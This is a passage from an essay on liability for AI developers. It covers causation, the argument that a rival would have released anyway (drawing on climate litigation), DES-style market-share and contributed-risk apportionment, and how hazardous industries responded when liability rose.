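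Ramakrishnan adds that juries usually decide carelessness and causation together in a single verdict, so strong evidence of carelessness helps a plaintiff with both. This makes the outcome hard to predict. If a precaution would have prevented one disaster in ten, as in the earlier example, a careless firm would owe nothing under the ordinary standard of proof, but under Calabresi's reasoning a jury might be able to hold it liable for the entire loss. Developers are likely to disagree about which outcome to expect, and the most confident ones will expect to pay nothing.

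His reply is convincing about developers that omit a relevant safeguard, but it doesn't help when a developer ran every test that a reasonable company would have run. The plaintiff then has to argue that releasing the model at all was careless, which Ramakrishnan thinks negligence law allows and Weil doubts. If that argument succeeds, causation becomes much easier to prove, because the model could not have hurt anyone if it had not been released. The developer could then argue only that a rival's model would have been available instead, which raises the same problem as the case of the poisoned traveller.

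Strict liability would not remove every dispute over causation. If a teenager with an existing mental illness dies by suicide after using a chatbot, the family must still show that the chatbot contributed to the death. Ramakrishnan suspects that even under strict liability, judges would covertly consider how careless the developer had been, and suggests more tentatively that some might dismiss more cases for weak causation. In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey regard AI's opacity as a smaller challenge than deciding whether one liability rule should cover all AI losses.

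A racing developer might also argue that bad test results would not have delayed its launch, because a rival was about to launch too. The House of Lords considered a similar argument in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997). A doctor failed to attend a child with breathing difficulties, and said that she would not have put a tube down his throat even if she had come. The Lords held that the hospital could not rely on this if not inserting the tube would itself have been negligent. The hospital won because responsible doctors might have made the same choice. By analogy, the developer would have to show that a reasonable company would have launched despite the results.

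A court would treat rivals' behaviour as evidence of what is reasonable, but not as conclusive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a tugboat company lost two barges in a storm that its crews could have heard about by radio. Most tugs did not carry reliable radios, but the court still found the company at fault because a whole industry can lag behind reasonable care. Developers that all skip the same test could therefore still be found at fault. Weil nonetheless expects courts in AI cases to look mainly at established practice, which could mean a low standard in a race.

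### Climate cases on "others would do it"

Climate litigation comes closest to testing the substitution argument, because every company that burns or sells fossil fuel can point to others that do the same. In 2015, Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a farmer and mountain guide from Huaraz in Peru, sued the German power company RWE. A melting glacier was filling a lake above the town, and he wanted RWE to pay part of the cost of protecting his house from a flood, in proportion to its share of the world's industrial greenhouse gas emissions. He first estimated that share at 0.47% and later at 0.38%. Columbia Law School's *What Lliuya v. RWE Means for Climate Change Loss and Damage Claims* puts the sum he sought at about €17,000.

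The regional court in Essen dismissed the case in December 2016. According to the law firm Ashurst, the court found no causation because the risk of flooding would remain without RWE's emissions. The higher regional court, the Oberlandesgericht Hamm (2025), also ruled against Lliuya but disagreed with the Essen court about causation. As Verfassungsblog's *Success Without Victory* (2025) explains, the Hamm judges reasoned that every emission adds to the danger, so the alleged risk would be slightly lower without RWE's. Because there are thousands of contributors, almost every emitter counts as a cause under the Hamm court's test, while almost none does under the Essen court's.

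German law therefore needs another filter, called adequate causation, which excludes highly unlikely chains of events and insignificant contributions. RWE argued that its emissions were insignificant compared with the global total. The court instead compared them with those of other emitters, and by that measure RWE was one of the largest in the world. Ordinary motorists and small farms would not be liable, because their contributions are tiny by comparison. Deutscher Bundestag's *Haftung für globale Emissionen?* (2025), a briefing from the German parliament's research service, adds that Lliuya could sue RWE alone even though it was not solely responsible. He asked RWE to pay only its proportionate share, so it would not have had to pay for everyone else's emissions. RWE could not use its operating permits as a defence.

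The claim failed because the danger to the house was too small. Court-appointed experts put the chance of a flood reaching it within 30 years at about 1%, and Climate Case Chart's *Luciano Lliuya v. RWE AG* reports that the water would have been only a few centimetres deep. Verfassungsblog criticises the experts for excluding rockfalls and relying on past data although the climate is warming. Morgan Lewis' *A German Court Goes Green* (2025) points out that the court's views on causation do not bind other courts, because it did not need them to dismiss the claim. The Bundestag briefing agrees but predicts that other German courts will have to engage with such a detailed judgment.

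RWE pointed to companies that had actually added to the danger, while Shell has argued more directly that others would replace it. The environmental group Milieudefensie asked Dutch courts to make Shell cut its emissions, including those from the fuel it sells, by 45% between 2019 and 2030. The district court agreed, but the Hague Court of Appeal overturned the order in November 2024. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright explains that Shell could have complied by giving up oil and gas sales, and the appeal judges thought competitors would then take its place and emissions would not fall. They considered the possible signal to other companies too speculative. A critic writing for Verfassungsblog (2024) points out that the same court rejected a similar argument in the *Urgenda* case in 2018, when the Dutch state warned that emissions cuts would drive companies abroad. The Dutch Supreme Court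 heard the Shell appeal in May 2026, and the law firm Loyens & Loeff lists how to treat effectiveness and causation among the questions before it.

In *Gloucester Resources v Minister for Planning* (2019), a company seeking permission for a coal mine argued that other mines would supply the coal if it didn't. An Australian court rejected this argument. The judge found too little evidence that other mines would replace the coal, and added that an unacceptable impact does not become acceptable because a hypothetical project elsewhere might have the same impact.

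In the Shell case, the Dutch judges had to decide whether an order would reduce future emissions, so what competitors would do next was directly relevant. Neither that case nor the Australian one was about damages, and a court awarding damages for a past injury does not have to make such a prediction. The substitution argument should therefore help a developer resisting an order to delay a release more than one facing a claim from someone its model has already hurt.

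The comparison with AI is weakest on measuring each company's share. Carbon dioxide from every source mixes in the atmosphere, so a court can compare companies by tonnes emitted, but there is no agreed unit of AI risk. Most AI injuries will also involve one identifiable system. If that system caused $1 billion of damage, its developer should normally owe the whole amount. Charging 0.38%, as in RWE's case, would reduce that to $3.8 million and remove nearly all the deterrent.

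The closest AI equivalent to a power station's emissions may be the competitive pressure that each release puts on other developers. Unlike emissions, which warm a glacier without anyone else making a decision, this pressure endangers the public only if rivals respond by taking less care. Weil therefore considers such contributions to risk too indirect for tort law. Someone who sued before an AI disaster would also face Lliuya's problem of proving a serious threat. A German court might find a 1% chance of catastrophe too low, although the Hamm judges were considering a shallow flood and might treat a far worse harm differently.

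### Why developers may still find the argument persuasive

A court awarding damages considers what the defendant did to a particular victim, while a developer deciding whether to proceed considers what would happen in the world if it stopped. A company can be responsible for an injury even if the public would have been no safer without it. Courts have good reason to ignore whether the public would have been safer, because if five developers could each escape liability by blaming the other four, none would pay or have a financial reason to be careful.

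When courts reject the defence that a rival would have caused the harm anyway, they preserve the developer's expected liability but don't reduce the reward for winning the race. A board that believes a rival will release in June still expects to lose customers, investors or a lasting lead by waiting until July. If those losses exceed the expected damages, the company will go ahead, even if its lawyers have said the defence will fail. The board's belief might be wrong, since in some of the game-theory models one developer's restraint slows its rivals, but a ruling on causation gives the directors no evidence of what those rivals will do.

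Arguing that a rival would have caused the harm anyway could even increase the damages. Ramakrishnan warns that a developer which defended a dangerous release by saying it could not reduce the risk would invite punitive damages. An internal memo containing the line "if we don't release this, they will" could hurt the company just as much, because it might show that the company knew about the danger and chose to proceed. A well-advised company may leave that reasoning out of its records but still act on it.

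## Court decisions that divide damages by market share or contributed risk

Even if a court rejects a developer's defense that rivals would have caused the same harm, the victim may not know whom to sue. Suppose ransomware shuts down a clinic, and investigators can tell that an AI model wrote the code but not which one. If three developers each have a third of the market, the clinic cannot show that any one of them is more likely than not responsible, so under the ordinary rule none of them is liable. American courts have relaxed that rule in cases against careless hunters, drug companies and makers of lead pigment, but New York's highest court refused to do so in a case against gun makers.

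### Hunters and drug companies

In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired at the same bird, and one of them hit a companion in the eye. They had identical guns and ammunition, so nobody could tell whose shot it was. The California Supreme Court held each hunter liable for the whole injury unless he could prove that he had not caused it, so that neither could escape liability by blaming the other.

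That solution depends on having every suspect in court, which was impossible with DES, a synthetic hormone that doctors prescribed between 1947 and 1971 to prevent miscarriages. Some of the daughters born from those pregnancies developed cancer many years later. Up to 300 companies had sold the drug, all using the same formula, and pharmacists often handed out whichever brand they had in stock. Judith Sindell's appeal involved only five companies, so the maker of her mother's pills might not have been among them.

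Three courts found different ways to let women exposed to the drug DES before birth sue its manufacturers: the Supreme Court of California in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin in *Collins v. Eli Lilly & Co* (1984) and the New York Court of Appeals in *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly & Co* (1989).

| Case | Whom the victim must sue | Who pays what | How a defendant can clear itself |
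|---|---|---|---|
| *Summers* | Everyone who might have done it | Each owes the whole loss | By proving that it did not cause the harm |
| *Sindell* | Makers of a "substantial" share of the DES the mother might have taken | Each owes its share of that market | By proving that it could not have made the pills |
| *Collins* | At least one maker of that type of DES | A single defendant can owe everything; several pay the percentages a jury sets | By proving that its pills could not have reached the mother |
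| *Hymowitz* | Any makers of DES for use in pregnancy | Each owes its share of the national market | Only by proving that it did not sell DES for use in pregnancy |

The California judges expected errors to even out over many cases, because a company with a tenth of the market would pay a tenth of every judgment instead of the whole of one judgment in ten. Justice Richardson objected in dissent that a company might have to pay even though it probably had nothing to do with the injury. He was right about any single case, and an AI catastrophe might happen only once. A 30% chance of owing all the damages would still have the same expected cost as a certain bill for 30% of them, but a company that had done nothing wrong could face an enormous bill.

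Market shares were also hard to establish. According to the New York Court of Appeals, California's litigants spent years on the question before settling on national figures. California's highest court ruled in *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988) that no company owes more than its own share, so a victim who cannot sue every company in the market recovers only part of the damages.

The Wisconsin judges thought fair market shares would be nearly impossible to prove, because so many companies had lost their records or closed. They told juries to consider market share where they could, along with other facts such as whether a company had tested the drug, warned of its dangers or kept selling it after it should have known of them. The plaintiff still has to show that each defendant was careless or sold a defective product. She cannot obtain punitive damages, because the court allows those only against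 a company that certainly caused the injury.

One item on the Wisconsin list is whether the company "took the lead or merely followed". A developer that released a risky model only after a rival had done so could use this to argue for a smaller percentage. But under the same list, knowledge of the danger counts against a company, and evidence that the developer followed a rival might also show that it knew of the danger.

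With nearly 500 DES cases pending in their state, the New York judges did not want to examine every company's conduct anew in each one. They based liability on the danger each company had created for the public as a whole, so a company could not escape liability by showing that its pills were shaped differently from the ones the mother took. Judge Mollen, dissenting in part, would have excused companies that could show this and made the remaining ones jointly liable for the full loss.

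Washington's supreme court presumed that the companies had equal market shares and let each one prove that its actual share was smaller. If some succeeded, the companies that could not document their sales had to make up the difference. The highest courts of Missouri and Iowa gave the daughters no remedy unless they could identify the maker.

### When competitors count as acting together

DES daughters also argued that the drug companies had acted together. Courts can hold every driver in a street race liable when one car hits someone, because the drivers at least tacitly agreed to race. But the courts in California, Wisconsin and New York all refused to apply this reasoning to the drug companies. The companies had relied on one another's tests and copied one another's marketing, which the judges considered normal in any industry and no proof of an agreement. AI developers that cut their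 testing because a rival has cut its own would probably escape this kind of liability for the same reason. The victim would need evidence of something closer to an agreement, such as an understanding that nobody would run a particular test.

In *Hall v. Du Pont* (1972), a federal court in New York considered the claims of 13 children injured by blasting caps from unknown makers. The six defendants made up nearly the whole American industry, followed a common safety standard and left some safety work to their trade association. The court reasoned that they might have controlled the risk jointly. If the children could show that one of the six had probably made the caps, each company would have to prove that its own caps had not caused the injuries.

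The *Hall* court thought holding a whole industry jointly liable might be fair for five or ten producers but not for a large, scattered industry, and the California and Wisconsin judges refused to do so for DES. Frontier AI has few enough developers that this kind of liability might apply. They would therefore take a legal risk if they set safety standards together, as Friedman hopes they will, because a court that found the standards too low might treat them all as having controlled the danger.

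### Guns and lead paint

In *Beyond Market Share Liability*, Rostron (2004) explains that courts have divided damages by market share for very few products because they require perfect "fungibility", meaning that every maker's version is interchangeable. He proposes a form of proportional liability for products that carry different levels of risk.

In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court refused to divide damages among gun makers by market share. A friend had shot and permanently disabled Stephen Fox with a handgun that the police never found. A spent casing showed its calibre, and the trial court divided damages by shares of the market for .25-calibre handguns, which made Beretta liable for about 6%. On appeal, a federal court asked New York's highest court whether gun makers owed victims a duty of care in how they sold their guns, and whether damages could follow market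 shares. According to the opinion on Justia, the court answered no to both. Hausman reports in *Small Arms Review* that the judges contrasted guns with DES, which had involved an identical product, injuries that appeared long afterwards and a legislature that had deliberately revived expired claims. Lexplug's summary, *Hamilton v. Beretta U.S.A. Corp*, adds that the gun makers had not all behaved in the same way.

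Courts disagreed about whether to hold lead pigment makers collectively liable. In New York, according to Lexplug's *Brenner v. American Cyanamid Co*, an appeals court refused to use market shares, partly because lead paint is not fungible. Wisconsin's highest court allowed collective liability in *Thomas v. Mallett* (2005). Thomas said that he had swallowed lead paint dust as a small child in the 1990s, in two Milwaukee houses built in 1900 and 1905. The Federalist Society notes that the pigment could have been up to 90 years old. Thomas had already collected about $325,000 from his landlords' insurers, so the pigment makers argued that he did not need a special rule. The judges replied in the majority opinion, on FindLaw, that a payment from one wrongdoer does not excuse another. A dissenting judge in the same case (Supreme Court of Wisconsin, *Thomas ex rel. Gramling v. Mallett*) objected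 that no other state had imposed collective liability in a similar lead paint case, and that companies might pay for injuries they could not have caused.

Wisconsin's legislature restricted the doctrine in 2011 with a statute that describes *Thomas* as "improperly expansive". A victim who cannot identify the maker must now prove that she has no other legal remedy and that the product that hurt her was "chemically and physically identical" to the defendants'. She must also sue companies responsible for at least 80% of the state's sales, and each pays only its own share. Different developers' models could hardly count as identical, though the statute might not apply if courts decide that a model is not a product.

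The older lead cases continued, but plaintiffs had little success. Foley & Lardner's *Seventh Circuit Confronts Wisconsin’s “Risk-Contribution” Theory in Reversing $6 Million Lead Paint* (2021) reports about 170 suits. Three went to trial in 2019 and produced a $6 million judgment against three companies. In 2021 a federal appeals court reversed it, clearing one company and ordering a new trial for the other two.

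### What the market would be for AI

The California judges counted only DES sold to prevent miscarriages when calculating market shares. The equivalent for AI would be to count only the kind of use that could have caused the injury, such as writing code in a ransomware case or imitating voices in a telephone fraud case.

Each common measure of a developer's size would distort the market shares. Revenue leaves out free users and gives too much weight to developers with expensive business contracts. Counting users gives someone who asks for a recipe the same weight as a company running thousands of agents. Tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, are a better measure of how much work it does, but they can misstate risk because summarising one long report can take more tokens than writing a short malicious script. Download counts are a poor measure of how much an open-weight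 model is used, because a single download may lead to no uses or to millions.

For the clinic, the best measure might be each developer's share of coding requests in the weeks before the attack. Companies that charge by the token should have much better records than the DES makers did. The period would have to be short, because developers often replace their models within months, whereas the formula for DES never changed.

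AI models are not interchangeable, since two models with equal use can differ greatly in how readily they write ransomware. A court that followed *Hamilton* would therefore probably refuse to use market shares, even with perfect usage figures. The closest parallel to DES is when several cloud companies host identical copies of an open-weight model and the victim may not know which company served the attacker. But she knows who developed the model, so she may be able to sue the developer without using market shares.

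Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further, raises the question of whose use to count. In *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, Sharkey (2024) argues that courts can treat the original model as a component of the later product. She cites a Supreme Court case in which a turbine maker could be liable for failing to warn about asbestos parts that another company had added. By analogy, the developer of an image generator might have to add safeguards after learning that people were fine-tuning it to produce sexual images of children. If any of ten fine-tuned versions could have caused an injury, the victim could then sue the original developer without knowing which version caused it, but would still have to show that the original model was defective.

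The component argument does not fit distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on another model's answers. The new model contains none of the original model's parameters, and the original developer may not have agreed to the copying. A court should normally attribute use of the new model to the developer that trained it.

### An example with three developers

Suppose three developers' models cause an average of $160 million a year in harm that victims cannot trace to a particular developer. Developer A has 50% of the use, B has 30% and C has 20%, but each use of C's model is four times as dangerous as a use of A's or B's. Assume that all three are liable and can pay. To divide the harm by contributed risk, a court multiplies each developer's share of use by its model's relative risk, which gives 50, 30 and 80, and charges each developer in proportion. On average, A pays $50 million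 a year, B pays $30 million and C pays $80 million.

| Developer | Share of use | Relative risk per use | Bill by market share | Bill by contributed risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 1 | $80 million (50%) | $50 million (31%) |
| B | 30% | 1 | $48 million (30%) | $30 million (19%) |
| C | 20% | 4 | $32 million (20%) | $80 million (50%) |

If courts divide damages by market share, every developer pays $1.6 million for each percentage point of use, so A's safer model gives it no cost advantage. If they divide damages by contributed risk, A and B pay $1 million per point and C pays $4 million. C then has to weigh a much larger bill against whatever it gains in the race by winning customers with a less careful product.

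Suppose C could make its model as safe as the others for $40 million, reducing total harm from $160 million to $100 million. Under market shares, C's bill would fall by only $12 million and the other $48 million in savings would go to A and B, so C would not pay for the improvement. Under contributed risk, C would save the full $60 million and would pay for it. Economists describe the weaker incentive under shared damages as dilution. Contributed risk avoids it in this example because each developer pays for the harm its own model causes.

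Contributed risk still gives C a reason to improve even if the substitution argument is partly true. Suppose half the criminals blocked by C's improvement switch to A or B, too few to change the shares of use. Total harm falls by only $30 million, but C saves $60 million under contributed risk, compared with $6 million under market shares. C's saving is more than the public gains from C's improvement alone. However, A and B face an extra $30 million in damages, which gives them a reason to block the same criminals.

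If C had built its model by fine-tuning an open-weight model from A, a court might hold A liable for the danger already present in the original. If fine-tuning had raised the relative risk from 1 to 4, A would take on $20 million of C's $80 million. A would then pay 44% of the total, B 19% and C 38%. But some of the added danger might have been possible only because A released a model whose safeguards were easy to remove, and this calculation cannot determine how much of that danger A should be liable for.

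Under a negligence standard, only C would owe damages if it alone had failed to take reasonable care. It would pay $32 million if damages were divided by market share, and the victims would bear the rest of the loss. It might have to pay all $160 million under the rule in *Collins*, although its model caused only half the harm.

### Whether a court could measure the risk

A court would need a risk estimate for the particular kind of harm and for the version of the model in use at the time. A single risk score would mislead the court, because a model that is unusually good at refusing to write malware may be bad at recognising a suicidal user. Expert witnesses could run the same dangerous requests through each model to measure how often it complies, but these tests would not measure how often criminals choose it.

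Even an imprecise estimate could improve on dividing damages by market share. If the court thought C's model was only twice as dangerous as the others, C would pay 33% of the damages. If it thought the model was eight times as dangerous, C would pay 67%. Even under the lower estimate, C would save about $33 million by making its model as safe as the others, provided that the court noticed the improvement, which is nearly three times what C would save under market shares.

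Biased evidence is more worrying, because a developer that tests little produces fewer results that a plaintiff can use, and so may look safer than one that tests thoroughly. The Wisconsin judges put testing first on their list of facts for the jury to consider, and a court could go further by presuming that an untested model is as risky as its riskiest rival.

Differences in logging cause a similar bias. Ramakrishnan notes that a developer which provides access to a model through its own servers can log how people use it, whereas an open release is often harder to trace. For example, A might cause 50 of 160 equally harmful incidents, B 30 and C 80. If 90% of A's and B's incidents can be traced but only 30% of C's, a court that estimated everyone's risk from the traced incidents would count 45 for A, 27 for B and 24 for C, and conclude that C was responsible for a quarter of the harm. But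 C caused 56 of the 64 untraced incidents, or 88%. Only the untraced incidents need the doctrine, so even an accurate estimate of C's risk per use, which gives it 50%, would assign it too little of the damages.

Letting developers clear themselves would correct much of this. A and B could search their logs for the ransomware and show that their models had not written it, leaving C as the main suspect. New York's refusal to let companies clear themselves made some sense when their proof depended on the shape of a pill, but for AI it would punish developers that keep good records. The Wisconsin judges handled missing evidence better by making the defendants bear the consequences. Courts would still need to watch for developers whose logs omit some uses of their models, such as requests that pass through another company's servers.

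### The case for extending these rules to AI

Ramakrishnan describes the DES decisions as the best-known example of courts relaxing proof of causation for a whole class of victims. He considers asbestos more important in practice, because courts there "radically reconfigured" the ordinary burden of proof, sometimes without saying so. If many people suffer AI injuries that they cannot trace to a particular model, some judges will probably seek a similar solution. Without one, a developer could reduce its expected liability by making its model harder to identify.

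The legal obstacles are considerable. The New York judges called DES a "singular case", and AI lacks the identical products and the decades of delay before harm appeared. Weil's plan to use punitive damages after near misses would not work for untraced harm where the *Collins* limit on such damages applies. Another objection is that it is unfair to make B pay 19% of the damages when there is an 81% chance that another developer's model did the harm. This objection is weaker if B was careless and had the chance to search its logs, a chance most DES makers did not have decades later.

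For models that run on their developers' own servers, *Summers* may be a better precedent than any of the DES cases. Few developers could have caused the harm, and each is better placed than the victim to find out what its model did. If all of them were careless and all were in court, a judge could make them share the full damages unless they used their logs to show whose model caused the harm. The judge would not have to measure market shares or the risk each developer contributed. Dividing damages by contributed risk would be more useful when the logs no longer exist or some of the developers are not in court.

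If the court could not reach C, New York's rule would leave the victims to bear 20% of the loss, C's market share. The rule in *Collins* would divide the whole loss between A and B, with A paying 62.5% and B 37.5% if their models posed equal risk per use. The victims would then recover everything, but A and B, the two safer developers, would together pay twice the harm their own models caused, while C, the most dangerous, would pay nothing.

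## What firms in other hazardous industries did when liability rose

Developer C in the last example paid nothing because no court could reach it. A firm can also shield itself from damages by giving its dangerous work to a small company with few assets or by moving it abroad, or it can give up the work. If AI developers mostly responded in these ways, higher damages would change who does the risky work without making it safer. Economists studying several older industries have found some of these responses, along with cases where higher liability seems to have made firms more careful.

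### Small firms and dangerous work

In 1973, Allied Chemical handed production of the pesticide Kepone to Life Sciences Products, a small company owned and run by two former Allied employees. Kepone dust covered the plant's floor, and its fumes occasionally stopped traffic in the neighbourhood. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 1999) recounts that the US Environmental Protection Agency fined Life Sciences $3.8 million, but the company was worth only $32 by then and never paid.

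Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) tried to measure how common such arrangements were, using data on small firms entering American industries between 1967 and 1980. Liability for workers' long-term illnesses rose sharply during that period. According to *The Judgment Proof Opportunity* (van ’t Veld, Rausser and Simon, 1997), the study rated each industry's danger by how often its workers came into contact with proven or suspected carcinogens. Small firms entered the more dangerous industries at a much higher rate after liability rose. Ringleb and Wiggins concluded that the wish to evade liability had increased the number of small corporations in the whole US economy by roughly 20%.

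That is a very large effect, and the study supports it only indirectly. It counts new small firms but has no direct data on large firms handing work to them. van ’t Veld and colleagues point out that small firms could have multiplied even if no large firm had spun anything off, because a company that can escape a big claim through bankruptcy has lower expected costs and can undercut a rival that would have to pay in full. Federal workplace safety rules also became much stricter in the early 1970s, so the change is harder to attribute to liability. Cancers take decades to appear, so a small firm could earn profits for years and close before anyone sued. Most harm from an AI system would probably show up sooner.

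In van ’t Veld and colleagues' model, liability sometimes favours small firms, but it favours large ones if a larger firm that spends the same on safety per unit of output has no more accidents in total than a smaller one. An AI developer with ten times as many customers as a rival probably wouldn't meet this condition for everyday injuries, since more use means more chances for something to go wrong. It might meet the condition for a disaster that begins inside the laboratory, because that risk depends little on the number of customers.

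Alberini and Austin studied whether liability made chemical spills less harmful. The number of American states that imposed strict liability for cleaning up toxic sites rose from 27 in 1987 to 40 in 1995, while most of the others relied on negligence. In the initial results, states with strict liability recorded more than twice as many injuries from spills as similar states without it, and still about 40% more after the analysis allowed for permanent differences between states.

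But states with bad spill records were also more likely to adopt strict liability. When Alberini and Austin modelled that choice, the result reversed, and strict liability predicted about half as many injuries. Simple comparisons between places with different liability rules can therefore mislead. The reversed result is not fully convincing either, because the model uses past spills and injuries to predict which states would change their law, and whatever caused those injuries may also have caused later ones.

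*Accidents Waiting to Happen* also found signs that risk had moved to smaller firms. Under strict liability, injuries rose with the number of small manufacturers in a state, whereas under negligence they rose with the number of large ones. According to the abstract of another version of the paper, small firms may have specialised in riskier processes, but their number did not necessarily grow. The study therefore gives some support to the idea that dangerous work shifts to firms that cannot pay, but less to the large increase in new companies that Ringleb and Wiggins describe.

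### Oil tankers after the Exxon Valdez

In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 raised federal liability for spills and let states set their own rules, and 20 of the 23 coastal states chose unlimited liability. The industry warned that responsible companies would leave American waters to shipowners who had rusting ships and nothing to lose.

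Brooks (2002), in *Liability and Organizational Choice*, found the opposite in domestic shipping. He used US Army Corps of Engineers records to measure how much crude oil about 20 of the largest oil companies carried themselves instead of hiring independent shippers.

| Year | Crude the large companies carried (million tons) | Their share of crude moved by water within the US | Their share of US tanker capacity | Oil spilled by tankers and barges (million gallons) |
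|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 55.5 | 28% | 31% | 4.0 |
| 1989 | 52.4 | 29% | 31% | 12.0 |
| 1990 | 109.5 | 62% | 30% | 6.0 |
| 1991 | 110.3 | 64% | 31% | 0.3 |
| 1993 | 99.4 | 67% | 34% | 0.8 |
| 1996 | 85.5 | 67% | 42% | 1.4 |

The amount that large companies carried by tanker in the United States rose by 114%. In Britain, where liability hardly changed, it rose by only 12% in 1990 and fell back the next year. The volume spilled also fell, from an average of 3.8 million gallons a year between 1980 and 1988 to 0.8 million between 1991 and 1996. Liability cannot explain the whole decline, because the Act also required double hulls and the number of spills had been falling since 1980.

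Brooks explains the shift with an invented example. A firm can do a risky job itself or hire a contractor that has only $500. An accident would cause $1,000 of damage, and care cuts the chance of one from 2% to 1%. The contractor takes little care, because it cannot lose more than it has. But a court might make the firm pay whatever the contractor cannot, and a careless contractor has more accidents. The table, calculated from his figures, shows how much the two businesses together gain if the firm hires the contractor.

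| Chance that the firm must pay the rest | Gain if damage is $1,000 | Gain if damage is $2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $7 | $17 |
| 10% | $6 | $14 |
| 50% | $2 | $2 |
| 60% | $1 | −$1 |

In Brooks's figures, higher damages reduce a firm's gain from using a contractor only if the firm has more than a 50% chance of having to pay for the contractor's liability. His conclusion that higher damages lead to less contracting out whenever the firm has any chance of paying is therefore too strong. Higher damages do lower the chance of paying at which hiring the contractor stops being worthwhile, from 70% to about 57%. But for a firm with only a 10% chance of paying, doubling the damages more than doubles the gain from using the contractor. Whether liability shifts work to firms that cannot pay therefore depends a good deal on whether victims can recover damages from the company that hired the contractor.

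The timing of the shipping data is also odd. President Bush signed the Act in August 1990, yet the large companies' share doubled for that year as a whole. Their share of tanker capacity barely moved until 1993. The large companies may have started preparing after the 1989 spill, and they could have operated chartered ships without owning them. A change in how the Corps recorded ship operators could also have caused the jump.

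Companies that kept the work did not always accept the liability. Many moved their American shipping into separate subsidiaries, often with unrelated names. Exxon's became SeaRiver, though Exxon denied that it was trying to avoid liability. Van ’t Veld and colleagues cite figures showing that single-ship companies owned 29.6% of the ocean-going tankers trading in the United States in 1980 and 45.5% in 1991. Most of those years came before the Act, so the rise may have had little to do with it. The figures also cover ships that brought oil from abroad, while Brooks measured domestic trade. The large companies may have taken direct control of domestic shipping while the owners of other tankers split up their fleets.

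### When parent companies gained protection

The clearest evidence on subsidiaries comes from a change that reduced liability. Under the American Superfund law, the EPA can charge companies for cleaning up toxic sites. Some federal appeals courts used to make a parent company pay an insolvent subsidiary's bill if the parent controlled the subsidiary or merely had the power to. Others made the parent pay only if it had abused the corporate form, for example through fraud. In 1998, the Supreme Court rejected the broader tests in *United States v. Bestfoods*, so parents gained protection in the parts of the country that had used those tests, while the law elsewhere stayed much the same.

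*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) compared plants in the two groups of regions between 1994 and 2003. It covered 6,953 parent companies, with an average of 2.8 plants each. Where parents gained protection, plants released 5–9% more toxic waste into the ground over the next five years, relative to plants in the other regions. They also made 15–17% fewer pollution-reducing changes to their production processes. Output and employment did not change noticeably, so the plants seem to have polluted more because they took less care. Pollution did not increase at plants without a parent company, which suggests that the ruling caused the increase rather than a regional trend.

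The increase was largest among financially weak subsidiaries and those whose parents were close to distress. The ruling also seems to have weakened subsidiaries, as the share with a high-risk credit score rose by about a percentage point from an average of 4.3%. Investors may have anticipated the benefit to parent companies, because shares in the most affected parents rose by about 1% more than others after the oral arguments, though not after the decision itself.

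This is stronger evidence than a count of small firms, because it follows the same plants before and after a legal change that their owners did not choose. Its main weaknesses are that companies report their own pollution and that nearly 85% of the observations show no ground pollution at all, so the estimated percentages may depend on how the analysis treats zeros. Akey and Appel also measure pounds of waste, not injuries. Still, the result closely fits the theory of judgment-proof firms, and the protection made a difference without anyone building a new plant or moving an old one.

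The Strategic Management Society's *New Study Suggests Major Chemical Corporations Hide Most Polluting Activities in Subsidiaries* describes research on 7,400 businesses in the 67 largest American chemical groups. But companies also use subsidiaries for tax, financing and acquisitions, so finding a group's dirtiest work in a subsidiary does not show why the group put it there.

In 2001, Texas began requiring oil and gas producers to buy private insurance for damage beyond their own assets. According to the American Economic Association, insurers set premiums partly by each driller's safety record. Using state records, Boomhower (2019) found in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* that small firms produced less and their environmental performance improved substantially. Most of the production they gave up went to larger firms with better environmental records. However, an oil well, unlike AI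 development, cannot move out of Texas, and insurers have seen enough leaking wells to know roughly what one costs, whereas they have no such record for catastrophes caused by AI.

### Firms that stopped selling

Vaccine makers are the standard example of liability driving companies out of a market. In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the US Supreme Court recounted that families filed nine suits over the combined diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough vaccine between 1978 and 1981, but more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the vaccine's three American makers withdrew. The third, Lederle, estimated that it could owe 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine. Congress responded in 1986 by limiting lawsuits and creating a compensation fund financed by a tax on each dose.

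There is no comparison group, but the timing and size of the claims make liability a convincing explanation for why companies left the market. They had little reason to stay, since they earned modest profits on the vaccine and had other products to sell. Their exit was also a bad outcome, because later research largely failed to support the claim that the vaccine caused permanent brain damage.

The effect of liability on light aircraft makers is harder to isolate. American manufacturers shipped nearly 18,000 private and business planes in 1978 and fewer than 1,000 in 1994. They blamed the decline on lawsuits, some over planes that were decades old. In 1994, Congress barred most claims against the makers of small planes more than 18 years old. Cessna, which had stopped making piston-engine planes in 1986, started again, and the industry's shipments reached about 2,800 in 2000. But recession,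 fuel prices and a glut of used planes had also hurt sales before the law, and the economy grew strongly after it.

The 18-year limit gave economists a better test of safety. Helland and Tabarrok, in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012), found that planes had fewer accidents once they passed that age and the manufacturer was no longer liable. Their evidence on pilots and owners suggests this was because people took more care when they could no longer expect compensation from the maker. Liability can therefore reduce safety when victims can prevent accidents themselves. Someone who uses an AI agent carelessly may be able to prevent the harm they suffer, but a hospital attacked by a stranger's agent has much less control over the risk.

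Liability can also affect innovation through suppliers. When the jaw-implant maker Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a polymer for the implants. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) compared innovation before and after liability risk rose for suppliers of such polymers. It found a large drop in new medical implants but no significant change in patents for the polymers themselves. The suppliers could easily give up the implant business because it was a tiny part of their sales. The study does not establish whether the implants that never appeared would have been safe.

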